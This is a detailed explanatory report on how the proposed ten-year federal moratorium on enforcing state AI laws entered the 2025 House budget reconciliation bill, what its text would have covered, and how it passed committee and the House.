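# How the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws entered and passed the House in May 2025

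## Where did the idea come from, and how did it enter a budget bill?

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee, chaired by the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into the tax and spending package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The ban, usually called the moratorium, was section 43201(c) of the House bill. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to the law firm DLA Piper, and the Senate later removed the ban.

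### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress usually preempts state rules by replacing them with its own, but the moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without a federal AI law to replace them. For that reason, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's *Policy analysis* for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the moratorium as a fallback for a Congress that could not pass a full preemption law.

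Budget reconciliation lets a tax and spending bill pass the Senate by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end debate on most other bills. Congress first adopts a budget resolution, which gives committees budget targets and instructs them to meet those targets by changing the laws they oversee. Each committee writes its part, and the House combines the parts into one bill. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, so reconciliation allowed them to legislate without Democratic votes.

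The Byrd rule allows senators to strike provisions of a reconciliation bill that are extraneous to the budget, including those that change neither federal spending nor revenue and those whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to a policy aim. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, a senator raises a point of order, the presiding officer rules on it, and overturning the ruling takes 60 votes. In practice, the presiding officer follows the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's expert on procedure. The House has no equivalent check, so a provision can pass there and still be struck in the Senate.

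### State AI law in spring 2025

Counts of state AI activity varied, partly because some covered bills and others covered laws, and presumably also because trackers disagreed about what makes a bill an AI bill. MultiState, in *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025), was tracking 1,009 AI-related bills across all 50 states in the 2025 sessions, and counted 99 AI-related laws enacted in 2024 and 61 so far in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 550 bills introduced in 2025, according to a Bloomberg story that Insurance Journal carried as *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025). The Transparency Coalition, a group that supports AI legislation, counted nearly 600 draft bills under consideration or already considered, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025).

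Supporters of the moratorium tended to cite the number of state AI bills, but enacted laws better show what companies had to comply with. Deepfake laws were the most common, according to MultiState, but industry worried most about Colorado's AI Act. The act, due to take effect in February 2026, placed duties on the developers and users of "high-risk" systems. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 while warning of a patchwork of state rules, and a year later he supported a moratorium of two to four years.

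### The 1998 model and the "learning period"

Supporters cited as precedent the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access and "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. The ban initially lasted three years, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. The comparison with AI is loose. A tax on an online sale falls directly on interstate commerce, which the Constitution places under federal power. A state rule on how an employer may use screening software is less directly connected to interstate commerce, so Zweifel-Keegan expected the legal case for an AI moratorium to be weaker.

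Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, applied the model to AI in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, published on May 29, 2024. R Street is a Washington think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. The paper proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on new AI-specific regulation for a set time while officials found out which problems needed it. Thierer also drew on a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would have stayed in force.

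Thierer wanted to restrain Washington as well as the states, by blocking any new general-purpose AI regulator and any licensing scheme. His plan left room for states in education, insurance and law enforcement. It set no time limit, and Thierer was concerned with new laws. The provision the House passed a year later, by contrast, bound only states and localities, ran for ten years and covered existing AI laws.

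Thierer (2024) took the proposal to Congress within a week, in testimony to the Joint Economic Committee on June 4. It reached Guthrie's committee the following spring, after a data privacy working group that Guthrie had set up asked for public comments, including on state AI laws. Thierer (2025) responded on April 3 with *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a letter to Guthrie and the working group's vice chairman and members. Thierer now preferred full preemption of state rules that burden interstate commerce in AI, but doubted that Congress could agree on what a federal framework should contain, and offered the moratorium as "a way out of this predicament."

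The letter also quoted Guthrie's own words to him. In March the chairman had said that the United States should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates," and had written that federal and state lawmakers should avoid "duplicative and burdensome new regulations." Guthrie therefore shared Thierer's worry before the letter arrived, but the letter shows that the committee had received the idea more than five weeks before the moratorium appeared in its bill.

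### What the companies and Ted Cruz asked for

OpenAI, Meta and Google had argued that state AI regulation would hamper the technology, according to Insurance Journal. In comments to the White House that April, Meta said state rules would raise compliance costs. At an Energy and Commerce hearing the same month, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, called for "one federal standard" in place of 50 state ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, agreed and said Congress had limited time to act "before the states get too far ahead."

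Asking for a single national standard is different from asking for a freeze on state law without a national standard to replace it. The difference was apparent at a Senate hearing in the week before the House markup, the meeting at which a committee debates, amends and votes on a bill's text. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. Cruz opened by praising the 1998 law, which he misremembered as a ten-year moratorium. At the end, he asked whether the four would support "a 10-year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, "or some form of federal preemption." Altman answered that it was unclear what a ten-year learning period meant, but that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great. The other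 three agreed, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*.

The exchange is weak evidence that the companies wanted the House provision, because Cruz had put two options in one question and Altman endorsed the second. It is better evidence about Cruz, who used Thierer's phrase and the ten-year figure days before the idea and the figure appeared in the House. Zweifel-Keegan reasonably inferred from the timing and vocabulary that lawmakers had been coordinating across the two chambers. When a reporter asked Cruz on May 14 about coordination with House Republicans, he replied, "We're engaged in ongoing discussions."

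### Guthrie's committee and the text of May 11

A separate bill to block state AI laws would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Industry groups had sought a federal privacy law that would override state ones for years, without success. MultiState saw the budget bill as a way to block state AI laws with only a simple majority and without Congress having to agree on a federal AI framework.

The House had already agreed, on April 10, to a budget resolution that instructed the Energy and Commerce Committee to cut deficits by at least $880 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2034. On Friday, May 9, Guthrie scheduled the markup for the following Tuesday. In the committee's notice, *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025), Guthrie spoke of wasteful spending, American energy and innovation, and Medicaid. The notice does not mention AI or state law.

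Guthrie's *Chairman Guthrie Op-Ed* (2025), which the Wall Street Journal ran on Sunday, May 11, also doesn't mention the moratorium. It discusses Medicaid, climate spending and tax cuts at length. One clause promises "resources to modernize federal information-technology systems," which fairly describes the spending half of section 43201. The other half was the moratorium.

Committee staff were more forthcoming in a memo to members dated the same day, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup on May 13, 2025* (2025). On page nine of sixteen, between spectrum auctions and Medicaid, they stated the ban and its ten-year term in one plain sentence. The committee released the bill text that night. By 10:56 p.m., Portuondo and Quiñones (2025) had published *House Energy and Commerce releases reconciliation bill*, which opened with the cuts to climate programs. The markup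 began less than two days later.

Guthrie said in June that the moratorium had been part of the package from the beginning and should have surprised nobody (Broadband Breakfast, *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium*, 2025). The moratorium was in the published text from the beginning, but Guthrie had acknowledged two weeks earlier that "we didn't socialize it" among fellow Republicans as much as he would have liked (Mueller, *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*, 2025).

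### The $500 million argument

The moratorium needed a connection to federal money to have a chance under the Byrd rule, and Section 43201 provided one. Subsection (a) gave the Commerce Department $500 million, available until September 30, 2035, to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (b) specified how the department was to use the money. Subsection (c) contained the ban on state enforcement, which would have lasted almost exactly as long as the funding was available.

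The text did not explain how (c) served (a), so Republicans explained it themselves. They argued that the government would be buying AI products from the commercial market. If those products had to satisfy many conflicting state laws, they would spread more slowly or cost more, and the department would get less for its $500 million. Suspending the state laws would therefore protect the federal investment. Obernolte told the committee that the moratorium was needed to "safeguard" the funding. Guthrie told Politico that its purpose was "to protect the integrity of this project," as quoted in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

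Critics replied that any such effect was incidental. If the Senate had struck subsection (c) and kept the rest, the Commerce Department would have received the same $500 million. The ban would also have covered software that no federal agency was going to buy, such as programs landlords use to set rents. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat on the committee, called the moratorium "a substantive policy, not a financial one" in an interview for Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures told the committee that the moratorium violated the Byrd rule. Obernolte answered that Republicans had made a "pretty straightforward case" for the fiscal link and that the parliamentarian would decide.

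The objection seems stronger, because the link to spending depended on a prediction about the AI market for which Republicans offered no estimate. But Daniel Pietragallo, a former senior assistant attorney general of Colorado, told an IAPP conference that the drafters had tailored the provision narrowly to get around objections and that it had a decent chance of becoming law.

In June, the parliamentarian found that Senate Republicans' rewritten version of the moratorium met the Senate's budget rules. That version made the moratorium a condition on billions of dollars of federal broadband funding, which tied it to spending much more directly than the House version did. The ruling therefore doesn't show whether the House version would have met the rules.

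### Who drafted it

Chairman Guthrie came closest to explaining where the moratorium came from. On May 14, he said that the language had originated with Obernolte and members of the House AI Task Force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had led the bipartisan task force, which delivered its report in December 2024, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Guthrie did not name the other members or say that the task force as a whole had endorsed a moratorium. At the markup, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat on the committee, contrasted the moratorium with the "thoughtful" proposals that the task force had developed.

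Obernolte has never disowned the provision. Defending it on May 20 against a letter from 40 state attorneys general, he said that "we specifically carved out exemptions" for broad consumer protection law, wording that suggests he helped write the text. In February 2026, he called it "a messaging amendment" that its backers had never expected to get out of committee (Route Fifty, *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says*, 2026). This account needs some caution because he gave it after the moratorium had failed. The provision was also part of the chairman's own text from the first day, with a budget argument built around it, which is more trouble than people usually take over a message.

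Thierer took credit only for the idea. In an interview excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer praised the language before Congress as "an ambitious approach" but denied having written any of it. The differences between the 2024 proposal and the House text fit that denial.

Guthrie's statement shows that Obernolte played a leading part, but the reporting identifies no member or aide as the author of subsection (c), and nobody has said publicly who settled on ten years. The number may have come from Cruz's question. It may also have come from the budget, since the committee's savings target covered ten years and the same bill delayed three federal health care rules until January 1, 2035.

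There is even less evidence about who asked for the provision. MultiState wrote that the AI industry had been lobbying Congress to preempt state law, but did not tie any company to this text. The named endorsements all came after the text was released. Pickering (2025), the head of the technology trade association INCOMPAS, wrote to Guthrie on May 19 in strong support of section 43201. Retail and apartment industry groups praised the moratorium in statements collected on the House Majority Whip's *Energy & Commerce* page. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* summarizes a June Financial Times report that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt a ten-year ban, and that Pickering had lobbied for it on behalf of members including those four. That is good evidence that large companies wanted to keep the moratorium once the House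 had passed it, but there is no documentation of whether any of them requested it before May 11.

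## What did the provision say, and which state laws would it have stopped?

Section 43201 exists in two versions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) released the first version, the committee text, on May 11 and approved it three days later. The bill reported to the House, which the US Congress (2025) printed on May 21, still had that wording. The second, the House-passed text, which the US Congress publishes as the official version, replaced it just before the vote on May 22.

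| | Committee text | House-passed text |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covered | Any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems | State and local laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" them |
| Interstate commerce | No mention | Only models and systems "entered into interstate commerce" |
| Exceptions | Four conditions, with "and" before the last | Three conditions, with "and" before the last, or a criminal penalty |
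| Meaning of "AI system" | "any data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that uses AI | "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that uses AI |
| Federal IT money available until | September 30, 2035 | September 30, 2034 |

Commentators often confused the committee's text with the text the House passed. National Law Review's *US House of Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10-Year Moratorium*, published on May 28, has a quotation ending with "the enactment of this Act," as the committee's sentence did, but the sentence the House passed ends with "interstate commerce." Hendrix (2025) collected eight comments the day after the vote in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, and one contributor cited a paragraph number that existed only in the committee text.

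### The ban

Subsection (c)(1) applied to every "State or political subdivision thereof," which includes cities and counties. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, because it banned only enforcement. The committee's version covered "any law or regulation," which could have included federal law. The House-passed text limited the ban to a state's own laws and those of its localities, which probably protected state attorneys general who bring cases under federal statutes.

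It is unclear whether "enforce" covered lawsuits between private parties. Brody (2025) argued in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* that it did, citing New York Times v. Sullivan, in which the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a private libel suit because a state court was applying state law. But that case was about what the Constitution forbids states to do, and a court need not read "enforce" in a statute the same way. The exceptions give Brody's view some support because they list "civil liability" among the requirements that could disqualify a law from exemption, and private suits are a common way of imposing such liability.

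The ten years would have started on the date of enactment. DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) noted that it was unclear whether states could investigate violations from that period after it ended. The House-passed text makes it somewhat more likely that they could, because it moved the ten-year phrase next to "enforce," so the period seems to limit when a state may act, not which conduct it may punish. On that reading, Colorado could have brought a case in 2036 against a company that ignored its law in 2030, if the state's deadline for doing so had not passed.

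Much also depended on the word "regulating." Cody Venzke of the ACLU, a contributor to Hendrix, pointed out that a law can regulate something without singling it out, as speed limits regulate scooters. By that logic, privacy and consumer protection laws regulate AI whenever a state applies them to it. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, thought courts might read an ambiguous text more narrowly, as covering only laws whose direct subject is AI. They relied on the presumption against preemption, under which courts assume that Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it clearly said so. They acknowledged that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a statute expressly overrides state law, as this one would have.

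The added words "limiting, restricting, or otherwise" may have narrowed the ban slightly, though Brody thought they made no difference. Courts often interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the words before it, and "limiting" and "restricting" both describe burdens. The ban therefore probably would not have blocked state grants for AI research, although Brody feared it would block even subsidies.

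The interstate commerce limit would have done little to protect laws on commercial AI, because the Supreme Court reads interstate commerce broadly and most software is sold across state lines. It mattered more for laws on governments' own use of AI. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, assessed 16 enacted state laws against the House text and a similar Senate version. It rated six as likely to be void, eight as possibly void and two as unlikely to be void. The last two were California and New Hampshire laws on how state agencies use AI.

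### The four definitions

Subsection (d) used the definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 federal statute. That definition covers machine-based systems that, given objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." The subsection defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a software component that implements AI and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn defined inputs into outputs. It defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any item listed in the table that operates wholly or partly using AI.

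AGORA's unofficial copy, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), omits the words "software" and "application" from that list. The official House-passed text omits them too, so this is not a copying error. The deletion probably changed little, because "data system" and "tool" still cover most programs and the definition of a model explicitly covers software.

"Automated decision system" was the broadest of the four terms. It meant a computational process that:

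- derives from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence";
- issues "a simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation"; and
- does so "to materially influence or replace human decision making."

Because of the "or" in the first line, a system can qualify through statistical modeling alone, without AI. Suppose a bank uses statistical modeling to build a formula from past customers' repayment records, as lenders did long before modern AI. If the formula scores loan applicants and the loan officer relies on the score, it is an automated decision system. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another contributor to Hendrix, listed credit scoring among the areas where the moratorium would apply.

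Brody went further and read the definition as "any meaningful use of a computer." That seems too broad, because courts usually try to give every word some effect, and this reading gives "simplified" almost none. But even Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who defended the moratorium in Hendrix, said its definition of AI was arguably broad enough to include advanced spreadsheets and databases. Chilson wasn't worried, because he took the ban to apply only to laws that single out AI, a condition the text does not contain.

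### The exceptions and the word "and"

The rule of construction, in paragraph (2), listed the laws that states could continue to enforce. Subparagraph (A) of the House-passed text exempted a law that:

- (i) has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI, helping its deployment, or streamlining procedures such as licensing and zoning so that people adopt it faster;
- (ii) places no substantive requirement on AI (on design, documentation or civil liability, for example), unless the requirement comes from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that treats non-AI systems with "comparable functions" in the same manner; and
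- (iii) charges no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

Subparagraph (B) separately exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty.

Venzke and Brody read the "and" before (iii) to mean that a law must meet all three conditions, which very few laws could. A ban on deceptive trade practices, for example, may well satisfy (ii) because it treats AI like anything else, but it fails (i) because its primary purpose is not to help AI. Frazier and Thierer instead presented each condition as sufficient by itself. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* also treated the exceptions in the committee text as separate.

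The revision of the text supports the stricter reading. The committee text had four conditions. Read literally, it required a law to have two different primary purposes: removing obstacles to AI and streamlining procedures. The revisers merged those two conditions with an "or" and put another "or" before the criminal exemption, but they kept the "and." Venzke thought this suggested a deliberate choice.

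If each condition were sufficient, (iii) would exempt most state AI laws, probably including Colorado's, because many laws charge no fee or bond. The moratorium would then do very little. But the stricter reading makes the clause on generally applicable laws nearly useless, because a law written mainly to promote AI rarely covers AI and non-AI products alike.

A court could avoid both results by exempting any law that meets either (i) alone or both (ii) and (iii). This reading comes closest to what supporters said the text did, but the court would have to add an "or" that the House left out. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told The Markup that it was reasonable to think one of the exceptions protected state privacy law, but that nobody could count on courts to agree.

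### Obernolte's claim about consumer protection

At a committee hearing on May 21, Obernolte told anyone who thought the moratorium circumvented consumer protection law to "read the freaking bill." According to The Washington Times (2025), he said the bill let states keep enforcing a law "as long as your law does not specifically target AI," and that this included all state consumer protection laws.

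Neither version contains that language. The closest is condition (ii), which protects less than Obernolte claimed, even if a court let it stand without (i). It requires a comparison with non-AI systems that have "comparable functions," and sometimes no such system exists. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports gave three examples in Hendrix: realistic deepfakes, facial recognition and the automated screening of thousands of job applicants.

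The moratorium would probably also have stopped state laws that limit how insurers use credit scores, contrary to what Obernolte said. Such a law does not target AI and may never mention it, but it regulates automated decision systems. To qualify under (ii), it would have to apply in the same manner to comparable models that are not automated decision systems, and nearly any model that produces a score meets the definition of one.

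Frazier and Thierer seem to have overlooked the same problem when they suggested that a state worried about AI bias in lending could strengthen its anti-discrimination laws for "all automated decision-making systems," which they considered technology-neutral. Automated decision systems were one of the three things the text barred states from regulating.

Obernolte's statement is good evidence of what the moratorium's backers wanted, but a less reliable guide to what courts would have done, partly because the meaning of the key term, "generally applicable," was unsettled. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found very little agreement among experts about what the term means in AI preemption proposals.

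### Five kinds of state law under the House-passed text

The moratorium would almost certainly have blocked **Colorado's AI Act**, which requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, conduct impact assessments, and adopt risk management policies. These are substantive requirements that apply specifically to AI, and no federal law imposes them. Haykel rated the act as likely to be void, and Chilson, on the other side of the debate, welcomed the prospect of blocking it. The act could be exempt only if (iii) exempted any law without a fee, and that reading would defeat the purpose of the moratorium.

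**A general consumer protection statute.** Suppose a state attorney general uses an ordinary ban on deceptive practices to sue a company whose chatbot misleads customers about refunds. If a law must meet all three conditions to be exempt, the company has a good defense. But a court could still let the case proceed by holding that the statute regulates how the company treats its customers, not AI, or by exempting the statute under (ii) and (iii), since the same ban covers a misleading website or recorded phone message. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* listed consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws among those the moratorium would likely allow. Most such cases would probably have survived, but companies could have contested them for years.

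Haykel rated Utah's 2024 AI law as likely to be void under the moratorium because it regulates AI expressly. The law requires some disclosures when consumers deal with generative AI and establishes civil liability for AI-related consumer protection violations. Its Republican sponsor said that deceptive practices were already illegal and that the bill "just clarifies liability when AI is involved." Utah might therefore have kept its general ban on deception but lost the law explaining how the ban applies to AI.

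The two versions differ most in how they treat criminal deepfake laws. The committee text had no criminal exemption, so it threatened even criminal laws written specifically for AI. The House-passed text exempts a provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty, so a statute could be only partly enforceable. Haykel gives the example of Virginia's HB 2124, which makes it a crime to use synthetic content for fraud or defamation and also lets victims sue. The criminal part would have been safe, but the moratorium might have blocked the right to sue. Virginia could have defended that right by arguing that the provision regulates what people do with AI's output, not the AI itself, an argument Haykel raised for a Wisconsin law on AI-generated political ads.

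The exemption also protected laws such as Utah's H.B. 238, which extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) cites that law as an example of what was at risk when the Senate version dropped the exemption. States could also have used the exemption to get around the moratorium by attaching criminal penalties to AI rules that would normally carry civil fines.

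New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models, was still a bill in spring 2025. Frazier and Thierer cited it and an Illinois bill as examples of the fragmented regulation they wanted the moratorium to prevent. New York later enacted it, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers.

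The moratorium would very likely have stopped New York and California from enforcing most of these requirements. The laws apply only to AI developers, and their main duties are forms of documentation, which the moratorium's text names. The word "documentation" makes little sense unless it includes duties on developers, because a model cannot write its own safety framework. That weakens the argument the states could have made that they were regulating companies and not models. California's whistleblower protections would have had a better chance of surviving, because they regulate how a company treats its employees.

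**Local limits on AI data centers.** The text never mentions data centers, but in May 2025 the National Conference of State Legislatures warned the committee that the moratorium would circumvent state authority over "the permitting, construction and operation of data centers." Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* developed the argument in 2026, when several Republicans who had voted for the bill were campaigning on local control of data centers. It points out that the definition of an AI system includes "hardware" and "utility," and that data centers contain equipment that runs partly on AI. It also argues that the exception for streamlining "zoning" and "permitting" only makes sense if the moratorium covered physical buildings. Guthrie gave this view some support at the markup when he cited data centers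 that draw power from another state as a reason a patchwork of state laws would not work.

This case is weaker than the ones against Colorado's and New York's laws. A building that houses AI computers is not obviously a system that operates using AI, and it is odd to describe a building as "entered into interstate commerce." In a list with "data system" and "tool," the word "utility" could easily mean a utility program. The words about zoning and permits could also apply to things other than buildings, since self-driving cars need licenses and delivery drones need routes and landing sites. Land use is a traditional local power, so the presumption against preemption should be strongest there.

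The risk would have depended on how a state or city wrote its rule. A rule aimed at AI facilities would have been more vulnerable than a limit on noise or water use for all large industrial buildings, which would probably have survived. Center for American Progress Action cites a New Jersey law requiring special electricity rules for certain data centers and the New York governor's order for a one-year pause on very large data centers. Both single out data centers, but a challenger would still have had to persuade a court that a data center is an AI system. In New York's case, the challenger would also have had to show that an executive order counts as a "law or regulation."

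## How did the moratorium get through committee and the House?

The moratorium passed the House as a small part of a bill about taxes, Medicaid and energy. Democrats forced a vote on removing it in the Energy and Commerce Committee and lost. The Rules Committee later rejected a second attempt to remove it, and the full House never voted on it separately.

| Date in 2025 | Who voted | What they voted on | Result |
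|---|---|---|---|
| May 13–14 | Energy and Commerce Committee | Amendment to remove the moratorium | Failed, 24–29 |
| May 13–14 | Energy and Commerce Committee | Communications subtitle, which contained the moratorium | Approved, 29–24 |
| May 16 | Budget Committee | Whole bill | Failed, 16–21 |
| May 18 | Budget Committee | Whole bill | Approved, 17–16, with four voting "present" |
| May 22 | Full House | Whole bill | Passed, 215–214, with one voting "present" |

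### The markup of May 13 and 14

The committee met at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, May 13, and adjourned at 4:17 p.m. the next day. It worked through four subtitles, on energy, the environment, communications and health. The communications subtitle covered only the auction of radio frequencies to mobile networks and section 43201.

Democrats offered five amendments to that subtitle, according to an unsigned summary, *Markup of Budget Reconciliation Text* (2025). Two would have spent auction proceeds on 911 systems and cheaper broadband. A third addressed conflicts of interest in the use of the proceeds, and a fourth would have required cabinet secretaries to take cybersecurity training before any auction. The fifth, from Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, was the only one that concerned AI, and it would have removed the moratorium. Much of the debate on the subtitle was about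 the auctions, as Carbon Capture Coalition's *5.13.25 House EC Full Committee Reconciliation Markup of Con. Res. 14* (2025) noted.

Pallone's amendment failed 24–29 and the subtitle passed 29–24, according to the official action sheet, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Some reports mistakenly give the second result as 30–24, which was the vote on the health subtitle. The committee had 30 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so the tallies fit a party-line split with one Republican not voting.

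Pallone then asked for a recess until 9 a.m., but Republicans refused. The committee moved on to the health subtitle, which included Medicaid and drew 22 amendments. The communications subtitle went to the Budget Committee "without amendment," so the moratorium still had its May 11 wording.

### The arguments

Republicans mainly argued that companies could not follow 50 different sets of AI rules. Jay Obernolte told the committee he wanted AI regulated, but only by the federal government. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that states would lose the power to protect their consumers. Pallone said they would be "powerless" against harmful algorithms, and Robin Kelly of Illinois said large technology companies could deploy dangerous products nationwide. A dozen other Democrats backed the amendment, including Kathy Castor of Florida and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts.

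Both sides agreed that somebody should regulate AI but disagreed about what should happen until then. In Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the moratorium made sense only to people who expected broad federal protections soon or who thought AI would turn out to be "completely benign."

Chairman Guthrie said at the markup that "we know we have to have a national standard" but only that Congress would "hopefully" find a solution, according to Privacy Daily. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez replied that a moratorium would ensure further inaction. She argued that technology lobbying had already kept Congress from passing the House AI Task Force's proposals, and that removing state law would take away whatever pressure Congress had to act.

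Obernolte thought state laws had the opposite effect. At a subcommittee hearing on May 21, he said that state legislatures "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and so resist federal ones, the IAPP reported. He cited the federal privacy bill that failed in 2024. Pallone had used the same bill at the markup to argue that Republicans had abandoned privacy legislation at the technology industry's request.

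Both accounts have some merit. California officials fought the privacy bill because it would have overridden their state's law. But House Republican leaders also opposed it, and the Republican-controlled committee canceled the bill's markup. State resistance alone can't explain that cancellation, so the episode only weakly supports suspending state law before negotiating a federal law.

At the May 21 hearing, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that Europe "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI by themselves. But the European Union limits national AI rules through a common AI law that imposes its own duties. This is a precedent for a federal standard, which many of the moratorium's critics also wanted, but not for blocking state laws for ten years without such a standard.

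The two sides also disagreed about who would benefit. Obernolte said the moratorium would help small companies, and Adam Thierer testified that contradictory rules would end up "decimating little tech innovators." Trahan answered that the winners would be "the Big Tech CEOs" who had sat behind President Trump at his inauguration (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). Compliance costs usually burden small firms more, because they have less revenue to cover them. But the moratorium protected companies of every size, and Congress could have exempted only small ones.

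Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, another witness, argued that a pause would allow preventable harm. Members had been discussing a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot. A federal judge had let a lawsuit over his death go forward, so his family could already seek redress under existing law. Kak worried that lawsuits come after the injury, while similar products were still spreading.

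### Constitutional power over AI

Obernolte also relied on Congress's power over interstate commerce. Opponents cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester made that argument in a letter written with Gary Marcus of New York University and lawmakers from six other states.

The Tenth Amendment argument is serious because Congress can regulate most AI products but cannot simply tell states what laws to have. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states legalizing sports betting. The Court held that valid preemption must rest on a federal law that regulates private parties or gives them rights. The moratorium addressed only states and came with no federal rules for companies.

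The moratorium's defenders could have answered that it gave companies a right to operate free of state AI rules. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar reading of the law that stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes, even though that law was also worded as a limit on states. A court could well have upheld the moratorium on that basis, but the question was unsettled.

### Support for a shorter pause

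Scott Peters, a California Democrat, told the committee that federal preemption might be appropriate for AI but that ten years was too long. He evidently still voted for Pallone's amendment to remove the moratorium, since its 24 votes match the number of Democrats on the committee.

At the markup, Obernolte cited the support of Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado. A spokesman for Polis told the IAPP that the governor was "generally supportive of a federal moratorium" to give Congress time for "a true 50-state solution." But Polis wanted the moratorium to last two to four years, rather than the ten in the bill.

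Pallone's amendment would have removed the moratorium entirely, and none of the other four would have shortened it. The vote therefore doesn't show how many members would have accepted a shorter pause of, say, three years.

### Would the ban have lasted ten years?

Obernolte tried to reassure critics of the moratorium's ten-year length by telling the committee that it would apply only until Congress passed a law with federal preemption.

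The text did not require Congress to replace the moratorium, and if Congress had done nothing, the ban would have run for the full ten years. Obernolte was right that a later Congress could have repealed or replaced it, as it could any statute.

The moratorium would also have made a federal AI law harder to negotiate. Such a law would ordinarily need some Democratic votes in the Senate, and companies that wanted relief from state rules would normally have had to accept federal rules in exchange. The moratorium would have given them that relief without federal rules. Some might still have wanted a permanent standard, since the moratorium would expire after ten years, but they would have had little reason to hurry.

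The drafters could have addressed this by making the ban lapse after a year or two unless Congress had passed a federal standard. Obernolte may well have meant it when he described the measure as temporary, but the bill left it to future Congresses to make it so.

### Opposition before the floor vote

State officials objected from the day of the markup, when Tim Storey, chief executive of the National Conference of State Legislatures, wrote to the committee's leaders to express "strong opposition." Besides raising the Byrd rule objection, Storey argued that the moratorium infringed on states' authority in a fast-changing field and that states needed flexibility to deal with privacy, fraud and public safety.

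A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general also wrote to Congress before the House vote. They called the moratorium's likely effect "sweeping and wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms from AI, Route Fifty reported. They said the bill would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws, some many years old, from both Republican and Democratic legislatures.

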